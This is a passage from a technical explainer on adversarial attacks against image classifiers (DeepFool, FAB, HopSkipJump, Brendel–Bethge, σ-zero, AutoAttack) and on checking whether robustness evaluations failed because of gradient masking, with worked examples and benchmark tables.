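If the model returns only its top label, the score is constant until the label changes. Ilyas and colleagues worked around this by adding small random noise to many copies of an image and using the share that received the target label as a score. They started from an image that already had the target label and moved it towards the original image. The attack succeeded on 90% of images, but the median number of queries rose from 11,550 to about 2.7 million.

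## How do attacks that project onto the decision boundary work?

PGD fixes a perturbation budget and searches within it for an input that the network misclassifies. An attacker can instead try to find the distance to the nearest input that the network labels differently, then check whether that distance is within the budget. If the decision boundary were flat, a single formula would give the distance.

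### The distance to a flat boundary

Suppose the margin is linear, m(x) = w · x + b, and equals a at the original input. A change r reaches the boundary when w · r = −a. The product w · r can't exceed ‖w‖‖r‖ in size, so r must be at least a/‖w‖ long. A change directly against w has exactly that length:

r = −a w / ‖w‖²

This is the projection of the input onto the boundary. For the toy cat, a is 0.3 and w is (2, −3), so r is (−0.046, 0.069) and the projected point is (0.554, 0.369).

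With more than two classes, the attacker computes the distance to the decision boundary with each rival class and takes the shortest. The rival with the closest logit may not have the closest boundary. For example, a class whose logit is 2 behind is 0.2 away if the gap closes at a rate of 10 per unit of distance, while a class whose logit is 1 behind is 1 away if the gap closes at a rate of 1.

### DeepFool

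Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, applied this formula to networks by treating the boundary as flat at each step:

1. Compute the logits and their gradients at the current point, and find the rival class with the nearest linearized boundary.
2. Project the current point onto that boundary, using the margin's gradient g in place of w.
3. Repeat until the label changes.
4. Multiply the total change by 1.02, because the projections often end on the boundary without crossing it.

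For two classes, this is Newton's method for finding a zero of a function. It needs only first derivatives, unlike Newton's method for optimization, which multiplies the gradient by an inverse Hessian. For an ℓ∞ distance, the attack moves every pixel by a/‖g‖₁ against the sign of its slope.

On one CIFAR-10 network, the average DeepFool perturbation had a norm 2.3% that of the image, compared with 2.4% for the L-BFGS method of Szegedy and colleagues and 12% for FGSM. DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image and L-BFGS more than 50. The comparison with FGSM is less fair, because FGSM had to use a single budget large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images. DeepFool doesn't guarantee the nearest adversarial example, because at each step it looks only for the shortest way across the boundary from the current point.

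### Dividing by a vanishing gradient

A DeepFool step has length a/‖g‖, where a is the margin and g is its gradient. The step is therefore undefined at a stationary point, where g is zero, and the one-step guarantee fails there too. One such point is the centre of the saddle with margin 0.04 − x₁² + x₂².

Close to the centre, the step is far too long. At (0.01, 0) the margin is 0.0399 and the gradient has length 0.02, so the projection moves x₁ by about 2, to 2.005, although the boundary is at 0.2. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so it would report a distance ten times too large. The limits on pixel values would shorten the step but not make it accurate.

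An attack that kept projecting would recover, because the formula also works from the far side of the boundary. The next five projections would take x₁ to 1.012, 0.526, 0.301, 0.217 and 0.201.

Saturation harms these attacks less because multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies both the margin and its gradient by 100, which leaves the projection unchanged.

### FAB

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, kept DeepFool's linear approximation but continued the search after the first success. Their attack, FAB, also handles pixel limits better. DeepFool projects first and then clips the pixels to the valid range, which can pull the point off the boundary. For example, suppose the margin is 1.9 − x₁ − x₂ and the input is (0.95, 0.75). Projection gives (1.05, 0.85), and clipping gives (1, 0.85), where the margin is still 0.05.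 FAB instead searches for the nearest boundary point among valid images, which here is (1, 0.9).

The second change is a pull towards the original input x₀. FAB projects both the current point x_t and the original onto the same linearized boundary, then averages the two results:

x_{t+1} = (1 − α) P(x_t) + α P(x₀)

Both projections lie on the linearized boundary, so their weighted average does too. The weight α on the original's projection is small when x_t is already close to the boundary. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, α is capped at 0.1 because the linear approximation is made at x_t and may be poor near the original.

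FAB then overshoots slightly to cross the boundary. Whenever the label changes, it records the point, moves 10% of the way back towards the original and continues. At the end, it searches the line between the original and its best example for a closer crossing.

The first run starts at the original input, so it can still get stuck if the gradient there is exactly zero. Later runs start at random points nearby. Once the attack has moved away from the original input, it uses the gradient at the current point, even when it projects the original input, so the gradient at the original input no longer matters.

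Croce and Hein tested FAB on a CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Under PGD with cross-entropy, the network kept 90.2% accuracy. Dividing the logits by a million before the attack lowered this to 12.9%, or 2.5% with a larger step size, so saturation caused most of PGD's failure. FAB lowered accuracy to 0.3% without rescaling.

The next table averages accuracy over six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models at five budgets each. FAB and PGD used 100 restarts.

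| Distance | DeepFool | PGD | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 58.8% | 46.1% | 45.5% |
| ℓ2 | 56.1% | 44.9% | 35.6% |

On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD beat FAB by 0.9 points under ℓ∞ and 1.5 under ℓ2. In one of the ℓ∞ tests on the smaller datasets, FAB left accuracy 17.1 points higher than the best attack did, so it can miss many adversarial examples.

Croce and Hein say FAB resists gradient masking because it depends only on the gradient's direction. That is true when the gradient and the margin shrink together, as they do when someone rescales the logits. If only the gradient shrinks, as it does near the saddle, the projection still lands too far away.

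FAB returns a distance, so one run gives the robust accuracy at every perturbation budget, whereas PGD needs a new run for each. But FAB also needs the gradient of every logit, which takes a lot of computation with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A targeted version reduces this by considering only one rival class per run.

### Starting from the other side

An attacker can also start from an input that the model already labels differently and work back towards the original. The Boundary Attack, introduced by Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, does this using only the model's predicted labels. It starts from random noise or, for a targeted attack, from an image of the target class. It then repeatedly combines a random sideways step, which keeps the distance to the original the same, with a small step towards the original. It keeps each new input only if the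 label is still wrong.

If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the sideways step, about half of those steps leave the input misclassified. The attack therefore shortens the steps when far fewer than half do and lengthens them otherwise.

On an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack's median adversarial example was about 15% further from the original image than DeepFool's. The Boundary Attack also succeeded on networks trained with defensive distillation, where FGSM failed. Its adversarial examples for these networks were further from the originals than those for undefended networks, by 8% on MNIST and about 50% on CIFAR-10.

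In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) replaced the random walk with calculated steps. Their attack, later called the Brendel–Bethge attack, starts from the closest image in the dataset with a different label. It finds the boundary by bisection, repeatedly halving the line between the two images and keeping the half whose ends have different labels. Ten halvings locate a crossing to within a thousandth of the line's length.

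The attack then uses the gradient to approximate the boundary as a flat surface and looks for the point on that surface closest to the original input. It also keeps pixels within their valid range and limits the step to a trust region, where the approximation should hold.

The saddle shows why the step length needs that limit. The attack starts at (0.5, 0.3), where the label is wrong. The first midpoint on the way to the origin, (0.25, 0.15), lies on the boundary. The gradient there is (−0.5, 0.3), which gives the attack a direction even though the gradient at the origin is zero. The point on the linearized boundary closest to the origin is (0.12, −0.07), but the true boundary curves away from the linearized one, so the label at that point is correct again. Shorter steps follow the curve to (0.2, 0), the nearest adversarial point.

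On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, this attack found adversarial examples at a median ℓ2 distance of 1.15, compared with 3.24 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. On their CIFAR-10 network, the distances were nearly equal, at 0.72 and 0.75. This fits the evidence that brightness thresholds hide ℓ2 adversarial examples on the MNIST network. But masking can't explain every gain, since the attack also beat PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50. At a very small ℓ∞ budget, it reduced accuracy to 37.0%, while PGD reduced it to 51.0%.

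*Walking on the Edge*, by Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), combines the two routes. Its attack moves quickly from the original to the boundary, then along the boundary to reduce the distance from the original.

### HopSkipJump

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, showed how to estimate the boundary's direction from labels. At a boundary point x, the attack adds many short random displacements δu and computes the average of

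φ(x + δu) · u

where φ is 1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. Displacements that point into the wrong-label region count positively and the others negatively, so the average points across the boundary.

If the boundary is flat, testing 100 random directions on a CIFAR-10 image gives an estimate of the gradient direction whose cosine similarity with the true direction is about 0.14. Using the exact margin instead of the label would raise this only to about 0.18. Labels are therefore nearly as informative as scores at the boundary, but not farther from it.

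In each round, the attack estimates the direction, steps along it further into the wrong-label region, and then bisects back towards the original. If the step restores the correct label, the attack halves the step and tries again. The table gives median ℓ2 distances on ordinary networks after a fixed number of queries.

| Test | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
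| CIFAR-10, any wrong label | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, any wrong label | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet, any wrong label | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, one chosen label | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| ImageNet, one chosen label | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

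On a distilled MNIST network with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, HopSkipJump succeeded on 86% of images within 1,000 queries and on 99% within 50,000. With the same budget and 50,000 queries, it reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network to 87.6%, close to the best white-box results of the time.

Later attacks are designed to use fewer queries. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions by testing both at a single well-chosen distance instead of locating the boundary precisely along each. It reports beating four earlier label-only attacks on six ImageNet models.

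The next table compares what the attacks need. A forward pass computes the model's outputs, and a backward pass computes gradients.

| Attack | Starting point | What it reads | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | The original | Logits and gradients | 7 forward and 37 backward passes on ResNet-50 |
| FAB | The original, then random points near it | Logits and gradients | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass per step |
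| Boundary Attack | An input with a wrong label | Labels | 1.2 million forward passes on ResNet-50 |
| HopSkipJump | An input with a wrong label | Labels | Up to 25,000 queries in the main tests |
| Brendel–Bethge | An input with a wrong label | Logits and gradients | About 10 to 20 queries under ℓ2 |

### Why a flat region around the original doesn't matter

On the plateau with margin 0.04 − max(0, x₁ − 0.2), the gradient at the origin is zero, so DeepFool and PGD without a random start both fail there. An attack that starts on the other side of the boundary might begin at (0.6, 0.6) and bisect toward the origin, reaching the boundary at (0.24, 0.24). The gradient there is (−1, 0), so the boundary runs parallel to the x₂ axis, and its nearest point to the origin is (0.24, 0). Bisection may query points on the plateau, but it needs only their labels, so the attack never uses the gradient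 there.

Gradients also tend to be more useful at the boundary. The two largest logits tie there, so no class can have a probability above one half and the softmax can't saturate. This fits Carlini and Wagner's finding that slopes were far larger at the nearest adversarial examples than around ordinary images.

*An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar argument for an attack that alternates DeepFool-like steps with moves back towards the original input. Its convergence proof requires a non-zero gradient only near the boundary, and Zhang, Chang and colleagues expect gradient masking mostly around the original data. But the attack starts near the original input, so it must first cross any masked region, and they use a random start to do this.

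### Where the walk can fail

The boundary point an attack finds may be only locally the nearest. The saddle has boundaries on both sides of the origin, and an attack that starts on the right ends at (0.2, 0). If the left boundary were closer, at −0.05, that attack would probably miss it. When Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on one image, the runs ended at two different places, at similar distances from the image. Bisection has the same weakness, because a line can cross the boundary several times and bisection finds only one crossing.

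Chen and colleagues prove that an idealized version of HopSkipJump that uses the true gradient converges to a point where the line to the original meets the boundary at a right angle. The nearest boundary point satisfies this condition, but points much farther away can too. They suspect that some targeted attacks get stuck in bad local minima because they start from arbitrary images, which may partly explain the large distances in targeted attacks on ImageNet.

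The proof also assumes that the gradient never gets close to zero on the boundary. A margin of (0.2 − x₁)³ breaks this assumption, because its slope is zero exactly where it changes sign. Each DeepFool step then covers only a third of the remaining distance, and the Brendel–Bethge attack has no direction to follow once it reaches the boundary. HopSkipJump isn't affected, because it uses only the labels, which are the same as for a linear margin.

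The Brendel–Bethge attack needs a slope at the boundary, so it fails on the earlier system that rounds pixels to the nearest 0.1. A label-only attack can still find the boundary, but rounding makes the boundary jagged. HopSkipJump's displacements are about 1/d times the current distance, or 0.0003 for a CIFAR-10 image at distance 1. Displacements this short may detect only one face of a step and miss the boundary's overall slope.

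Randomness also blurs the decision boundary. Chen and colleagues had to make HopSkipJump's bisection less precise to keep the attack stable against a classifier that takes a vote over randomly perturbed copies of the input.

Query limits can also stop a label-only attack. Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests per minute in 2019. At that rate, 20,000 queries take 11 minutes and 1.2 million take 11 hours. A service could also look for long runs of similar images or refuse to label uncertain inputs, which would keep the attacker from probing the boundary.

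### Projecting onto the budget can undo progress

PGD's projection returns a point to the norm ball to keep the perturbation within budget. It does this without using the model's output, so it can undo the gradient step's progress. Projection onto the decision boundary uses the model's output but doesn't enforce the budget, so the resulting point may lie outside the norm ball.

Suppose the margin is 0.12 − x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 10x₂², the ℓ∞ budget is 0.1 and the attack is at (0.10, 0), where the margin is 0.02. A signed gradient step of 0.03 moves the point to (0.13, 0.03), where the margin is −0.004 and the model misclassifies it. Projection onto the budget then moves the point back to (0.10, 0.03), where the margin is 0.026, higher than before the step. A short enough step would have avoided the increase.

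Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Gradient Descent*, replaced this projection with a penalty. Their targeted attack, CGD, minimizes

w · L_class + (1 − w) · Σ (overrun)²

The first term, L_class, adds up how far each class's logit exceeds the target's. The attack may leave the norm ball during the search, but a penalty applies to the overrun, the distance by which a pixel exceeds its limit. The attack gives this penalty more weight if the image moves too far outside the ball. At every step, it also rounds and clips a copy of the image to check for success.

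With the same classification loss, CGD found on average 0.3–1.3% more adversarial examples than Auto-PGD. The difference was statistically significant in 11 of 16 combinations of model, dataset and budget. CGD also took 11–19% less time. It found up to 13.6% more adversarial examples on ImageNet than Auto-PGD with older losses, but much of that gain came from the new loss.

Even the smaller gain may not come entirely from removing the projection. CGD has a different step rule from Auto-PGD and uses the size of each pixel's slope, not just its sign. Lin and colleagues also tuned CGD's starting threshold for each defence, while Auto-PGD ran without tuning. Projection onto the budget therefore seems to weaken PGD only slightly on these adversarially trained models.

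### The fewest changed values

Recent work has extended the search for the smallest change to ℓ0 distance. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025), in *σ-zero*, replace the count of changed values, which has no useful gradient, with the smooth sum

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The attack lowers the margin until the label changes, then reduces this sum until the label changes back, and repeats. After each step, it sets changes below a cutoff to exactly zero. The cutoff rises while the label is wrong and falls while it is right, so the search stays close to the boundary.

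The table gives the median number of values that each attack changed. An image that the model already misclassifies counts as needing no change. FMN is a fast gradient attack that also looks for the smallest perturbation. The Brendel–Bethge attack appears twice, once with its software's default starting point and once starting from an image with a different label.

| Model | σ-zero | Brendel–Bethge, default start | Brendel–Bethge, image start | FMN |
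|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, TRADES | 9 | 18 | 89 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained with extra data | 11 | Failed on 85% of images | 16 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ1 attacks | 32 | Failed on 72% of images | 34 | 52 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-18 | 5 | Not tested | 7 | 12 |
| ImageNet, one ℓ∞-trained model | 23 | Not tested | 31 | 58 |

The two Brendel–Bethge columns show that the attack's results depend heavily on its starting point. On CIFAR-10, the attack often failed to find any wrong label from the default start, but always found one when it started from another image. On the MNIST network, starting from another image gave a much worse result than the default.

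σ-zero was also much faster than the Brendel–Bethge attack with an image start. On the ordinary ResNet-18, Cinà and colleagues measured 1.2 seconds per image compared with 232. It beat the fixed-budget attacks, including Sparse-RS, in most tests, although Sparse-RS had only 2,000 queries.

σ-zero found an adversarial example for every image on all the models in the table, given enough changed values. But it starts at the original input with no random displacement, and the smooth sum has zero slope there. At an exact stationary point of the margin, it would therefore have no direction in which to take its first step.

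## How do the methods compare, and how can a stalled attack be told from a robust model?

When an attack finds no adversarial example, either it stalled or none exists within the perturbation budget. Running a second attack with different weaknesses can help show which, so it matters which attacks fail for the same reasons. In the table, "works" means only that the given cause of failure doesn't stop the method.

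| Method | What it reads | Typical cost per image | Stationary point | Gradient rounded to zero | Misleading gradient | No useful derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Gradient | 1 gradient | Fails | Fails | Can move the wrong way | Fails |
| PGD with cross-entropy and a random start | Gradients | 20 to 100 gradients per run | Escapes saddles, not plateaus | Fails | Can stall on a low peak | Fails |
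| Auto-PGD with the margin or DLR loss | Logits, gradients | 100 gradients per run | As PGD | Works | Can stall | Fails |
| Curvature-based steps | Gradients at displaced points | A few extra gradients per step | Escapes saddles, not plateaus | Fails with cross-entropy | Works only if the curvature holds over the step | Fails |
| PGD with BPDA | Gradients through a substitute component | As PGD | As PGD | Depends on the loss | Depends on the substitute | Works if the substitute is close |
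| FAB | Logits, gradients | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass per step | First run can stall | Works | Can fail completely | Fails |
| Transfer | Another model's gradients | 1 query to the target | Works if the models share weaknesses | Same | Same | Same |
| Random noise | Labels | 1 query per draw | Weak in high dimensions | Same | Same | Same |
| NES or SPSA | Scores | Thousands of queries | Crosses small plateaus, can stall at a saddle | Works on logits | Can stall | Works if the displacement is wide |
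| Square Attack | Scores | 5,000 to 10,000 queries | Usually works | Works on logits | Usually works | Works |
| Gradient-guided Random Search | Logits, gradients | Up to 10,000 steps | Falls back on random proposals | Works | Rejects bad proposals | Falls back on random proposals |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | Up to 25,000 queries | Works | Works | Can end at a distant boundary point | Works unless the boundary is jagged |

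### AutoAttack's four members

Every method in the table has a weakness, so Croce and Hein combined four attacks that tend to fail on different models. Their ensemble, AutoAttack, counts an image as broken if any one of the four fools the model:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, in one run of 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted DLR loss, in nine runs of 100 steps. Each run aims at one of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
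- FAB, with the same nine targets.
- Square Attack, in one run of 5,000 queries.

The targeted loss for a class t is

−(Z_y − Z_t) / (Z_(1) − (Z_(3) + Z_(4))/2)

where Z_(3) and Z_(4) are the third- and fourth-largest logits. The ordinary DLR denominator, Z_(1) − Z_(3), would cause a problem when t is the third-ranked class. While the label was still correct, the numerator and denominator would be equal, so the loss would stay at −1 and give no gradient.

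Targeting several classes in turn helps because an untargeted attack moves toward whichever wrong class is currently closest, and another class may be easier to reach. Outside MNIST, the targeted version of Auto-PGD reduced accuracy further than the untargeted version on 35 of 36 models. On one CIFAR-10 network, it lowered accuracy from 48.41% to 35.93%.

The next table shows how accurate six networks remained under each member. The fourth network, which Xiao and colleagues published in 2020, uses k-winners-take-all units. Each layer keeps its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so a small change to the image can alter which outputs are kept and make the logits jump.

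| Network | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB, targeted | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| CIFAR-10, Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
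| CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 98.53% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
| MNIST, Atzmon and colleagues | 99.35% | 99.10% | 94.16% | 95.26% | 90.86% | 90.85% |

On the k-winners-take-all network, FAB found no adversarial examples, and the better version of Auto-PGD left accuracy 12 points higher than Square Attack did. The gradient attacks still succeeded on 1.94% of images that Square Attack missed. On the nine MNIST models tested, Square Attack left the lowest accuracy on eight and tied for lowest on the ninth. Brightness thresholds like those in Mądry and colleagues' network may partly explain the MNIST results, because Square Attack's large shifts can cross them.

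On the other CIFAR-10 models, Square Attack was never the strongest of the four attacks, but it is useful there as a check on the others because it needs no gradient. Targeted Auto-PGD was the most dependable, never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any model. Each of the other three fell at least 59 points behind on at least one model.

AutoAttack reduced accuracy below the originally reported figure for 48 of 49 models from published defences. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The exception was Qin and colleagues' network with the penalty on γ, which had 52.84% accuracy under AutoAttack and 52.81% in the original evaluation, which used 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

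For randomized defences, Croce and Hein modified the ensemble to average 20 gradients for each Auto-PGD step and 20 scores for each Square Attack proposal. They also left FAB out for three of the six models, because it returns points so close to the boundary that a small random variation in the model can restore the correct label.

### AttackBench

Papers that introduce an attack usually compare it with other attacks on their own choice of models, code and number of steps. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) gave every attack the same limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They tested 102 implementations of about 20 gradient-based attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and, after dropping weak implementations, 35 on four ImageNet models. The paper reports 815 experiments, though these numbers give 650.

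Their score, called optimality, covers all budgets at once. For each image they record the smallest successful change that any of the tested attacks found. This gives a curve of accuracy against budget for an imaginary best attack, which reaches zero at some budget ε₀. The score is

(B − A) / (B − A*)

where A is the area under an attack's own curve up to ε₀, A* is the area under the best curve, and B is the model's ordinary accuracy times ε₀. Suppose a model labels two images correctly, and the smallest known changes that fool it are 1 and 2. Then ε₀ = 2, B = 2 and A* = 1.5. An attack that needs changes of 1.5 and 2.5 has A = 1.75, so it scores 0.25/0.5, or 50%.

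The table gives average scores on the CIFAR-10 models for ℓ∞ changes. The last three rows show the weakest implementation of each attack.

| Attack | Images fooled at any distance | Optimality |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, targeted | 100% | 97.6% |
| Auto-PGD | 100% | 97.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 99.9% | 94.6% |
| FGSM | 97.6% | 62.9% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 46.8% |
| Brendel–Bethge | 42.9% | 32.0% |

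The Brendel–Bethge score comes from Foolbox's implementation with default settings. The attack's success rate is probably low because it failed to find a starting point, as in the σ-zero tests.

Implementations of the same attack could differ more than different attacks did. Under an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of all the pixel changes, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% with its original code and about 26% in another library. That library made five random starts by default instead of one, which used up the allowed passes before the search reached small budgets. On ImageNet with ℓ∞ changes, the original code scored 39.1% and a third library's version 97.0%. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original code used the cross-entropy loss and the third library used DLR. The loss probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because only one of the four ImageNet models was undefended. An attack that failed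 completely on that model but did well on the other three would still average near 73%.

Most of the top attacks divide the gradient by its length or take its sign, so small gradients don't hinder them, though zero gradients still do. No attack reached 100%, so combining attacks still helps.

The benchmark left out gradient-free attacks, which limits what can be concluded from a high score on a masked model. On one of its CIFAR-10 models, the k-winners-take-all network, four of the six ℓ0 implementations scored above 90%, compared with one of six on an ordinary robust model. The attacks may have agreed because they all came close to the true minimum, or because they all missed the same adversarial examples. Since the best curve comes from the same attacks, the score would be high in either case.

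### RobustBench and a gain that disappeared

RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank defended models and has more than 120 entries. Its standard rules exclude models with zero input gradients, random outputs or an optimization loop inside the prediction. According to RobustBench, defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without improving robustness much, unless they come with a proof of robustness.

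RobustBench ranks models by best known robust accuracy, so outside researchers can lower an entry's score with an attack designed for that model. The top two CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255, both from 2024, show why such attacks matter. The leader is an adversarially trained network with 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images and 73.71% under AutoAttack. The second is the same network with MeanSparse, an operation that suppresses small deviations of internal features from their average. MeanSparse appeared to add 1.57 points, with accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack. Auto-PGD with BPDA then reduced accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's 73.71%.

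RobustBench also marks entries for which AutoAttack may be unreliable, which it does when Square Attack does better than the gradient attacks. The MeanSparse entry doesn't have this mark. The gradient attack on it needed a better derivative, but Square Attack, which uses random search, was too weak to reveal that.

### What to check before trusting a failed attack

Masking can distort comparisons between models by affecting some more than others. Lee and Chandrakasan compared CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in width. Under ordinary PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, the widest network's robust accuracy was 10.14 points higher than the narrowest's. After they corrected for saturation and smoothed the kinks in the networks, the difference was 0.41 points.

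The quickest check is to count the inputs whose gradient is exactly zero before the attack's first step. Repeating the count with the margin instead of cross-entropy helps identify the cause. If only the cross-entropy gradient is zero, the softmax has saturated. If both are zero, the input may lie on a plateau or at a saddle, or some component may have no useful derivative. The ballot study showed that the count doesn't predict how much accuracy will fall once the attack is repaired.

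A finite-difference check measures the slope along a direction v from the model's outputs alone and compares it with the slope from backpropagation:

[L(x + hv) − L(x − hv)] / 2h

A mismatch at small h points to a bug, a rounding problem or a component with a false derivative. If it appears only when h is close to the budget, the slope is correct but doesn't hold over the distance the attack has to cover. Four examples from earlier sections follow.

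| Example | Slope from backpropagation | Difference at h = 0.001 | Difference at a wide h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss 0.6 + t − 250t³ | 1 | 1.00 | −1.50 at h = 0.1 |
| Margin of the toy cat with rounded pixels, along (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 8.33 at h = 0.06 |
| Margin at the saddle, along x₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 at h = 0.21 |
| Cross-entropy at a logit gap of 110, in 32-bit arithmetic | 0 | 0 | 0 unless the gap falls below about 17 |

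In the third row, the formula misses the change in margin because both displaced points at the saddle have the same margin, so their difference is zero. Comparing their average with the margin at the centre reveals the change. In the last row, measuring the margin instead of the loss solves the problem. The displacement h shouldn't be too small, because rounding alone can change the measured slope by about 0.06 when h is a millionth and the loss is near 1 in 32-bit arithmetic.

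Raising the budget tests the attack on a problem where it should succeed. A larger norm ball contains every point of a smaller one, so true robust accuracy can't rise with the budget. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey. The model gives that grey image a single label, so true robust accuracy can't exceed 10% on CIFAR-10, where all ten classes are equally common, and a higher measurement means the attack has failed.

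Running more steps can show whether an attack stopped too early. Lee and Chandrakasan trained one CIFAR-10 network with an unusually strong penalty on large weights and another with no penalty. Five steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 7.11% with the penalty and 0.12% without it, which made the penalty appear useful. After 100 steps, the penalized network's accuracy fell below 0.1%. An accuracy curve that has levelled off is only weak evidence of robustness, because a stuck attack also produces one.

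Restarts help when success depends on the starting point. They change nothing if every start lands on the same plateau.

The last check compares the white-box attack with noise, transferred examples and random search. A white-box attacker could have submitted any image that these methods found, so if they fool the model on an image where the white-box attack fails, that attack has definitely missed an adversarial example. Comparing image by image is best, because two attacks can leave the same accuracy while fooling the model on different images. If the weaker methods find nothing new, the result is less conclusive, because they may be too weak to find what the white-box attack missed.

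### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues turned several of these checks into an automatic procedure. It computes six indicators, each tied to a repair:

1. The gradient is zero or the software can't compute it. The repair is BPDA or, for a saturated softmax, an attack on the logits.
2. The loss is unstable near the image. The procedure samples 100 points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 and checks whether the loss differs from its original value by 10% or more on average. The repair is to average the loss over random displacements.
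3. The attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a later point that isn't one. The repair is to keep the best point.
4. The loss was still improving when the attack stopped. If the best loss changed by at least 1% of its total range during the last ten steps, the attack needs more steps or a different step size.
5. The altered image fools a substitute model but not the target. The attack then has to take account of the part of the defence that the substitute leaves out.
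6. The attack fails even with an unlimited budget. The repair is to change the loss.

The first two checks run on ten images before the attack starts. The third, fourth and fifth run on the finished attack, and the sixth runs last, if the attack still fails. Pintor and colleagues applied the procedure to seven defences, with 100 test images each. The next table compares the original evaluation with Auto-PGD and with the repaired attack. The budget was 0.5 on MNIST, the dataset used for distillation, and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

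| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector of adversarial inputs | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
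| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

For k-winners-take-all, the repaired attack averaged the loss over 2,000 noisy copies of the image. It reduced accuracy to 9%, compared with 18.50% for AutoAttack on the full test set, so a gradient attack adapted to this network may do better than random search. However, the 9% comes from a small sample, and two indicators remained active, so the true figure could be lower still.

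Deep neural rejection rejects inputs that look unlike its training data. Its scores for such an input are nearly equal, so the denominator of the DLR loss becomes extremely small and the loss saturates, even though it was designed to avoid saturation.

The results show that the indicators can find known problems and that the repairs work. The results are weaker evidence that the method would catch new problems, because Pintor and colleagues mostly chose defences whose evaluations other researchers had already shown to be wrong. They used only two networks as controls, one undefended and one adversarially trained, and neither triggered any indicator.

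Pintor and colleagues also ran Auto-PGD on six more robust models, including several from RobustBench. The sixth indicator was active for every model, on between two and ten of the ten images tested, and they called all six evaluations unreliable. That seems too strong, because failing with an unlimited budget proves that an attack can get stuck on a model, but not that it misses adversarial examples within 8/255. Auto-PGD also sets its first step to twice the budget, so changing the budget may change its behavior. They didn't repair these attacks, so they didn't measure whether doing so would lower the models' accuracy.

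### Why passing every test is not proof

All these tests check for known ways an attack can fail, and Pintor and colleagues compare them to software tests, which can't show that a program has no bugs. A network could have accurate gradients, lower accuracy at larger budgets and the same result after every restart, and still have an adversarial example in a small region that no run enters.

Researchers can also test an attack on a model whose best perturbation they can calculate. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) did this with small linear networks they had trained. The cosine between PGD's perturbation and the best one was 0.92 to 0.97, while the average for random directions was zero. But gradients are most reliable in linear networks, so this result provides little evidence about how well attacks work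 on networks with masked gradients.

Inspecting an attack's path doesn't settle whether the attack stalled or the model is robust, either. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded 20-step PGD runs on 3,000 images for each of three networks. The small experiment used one dataset, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale images of clothing), and one architecture with two convolutional layers. Two of the networks were adversarially trained, one with a budget of 0.1 and the other with 0.2.

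| Training | Accuracy at a budget of 0.1 | Accuracy at a budget of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 75.26% | 68.24% |

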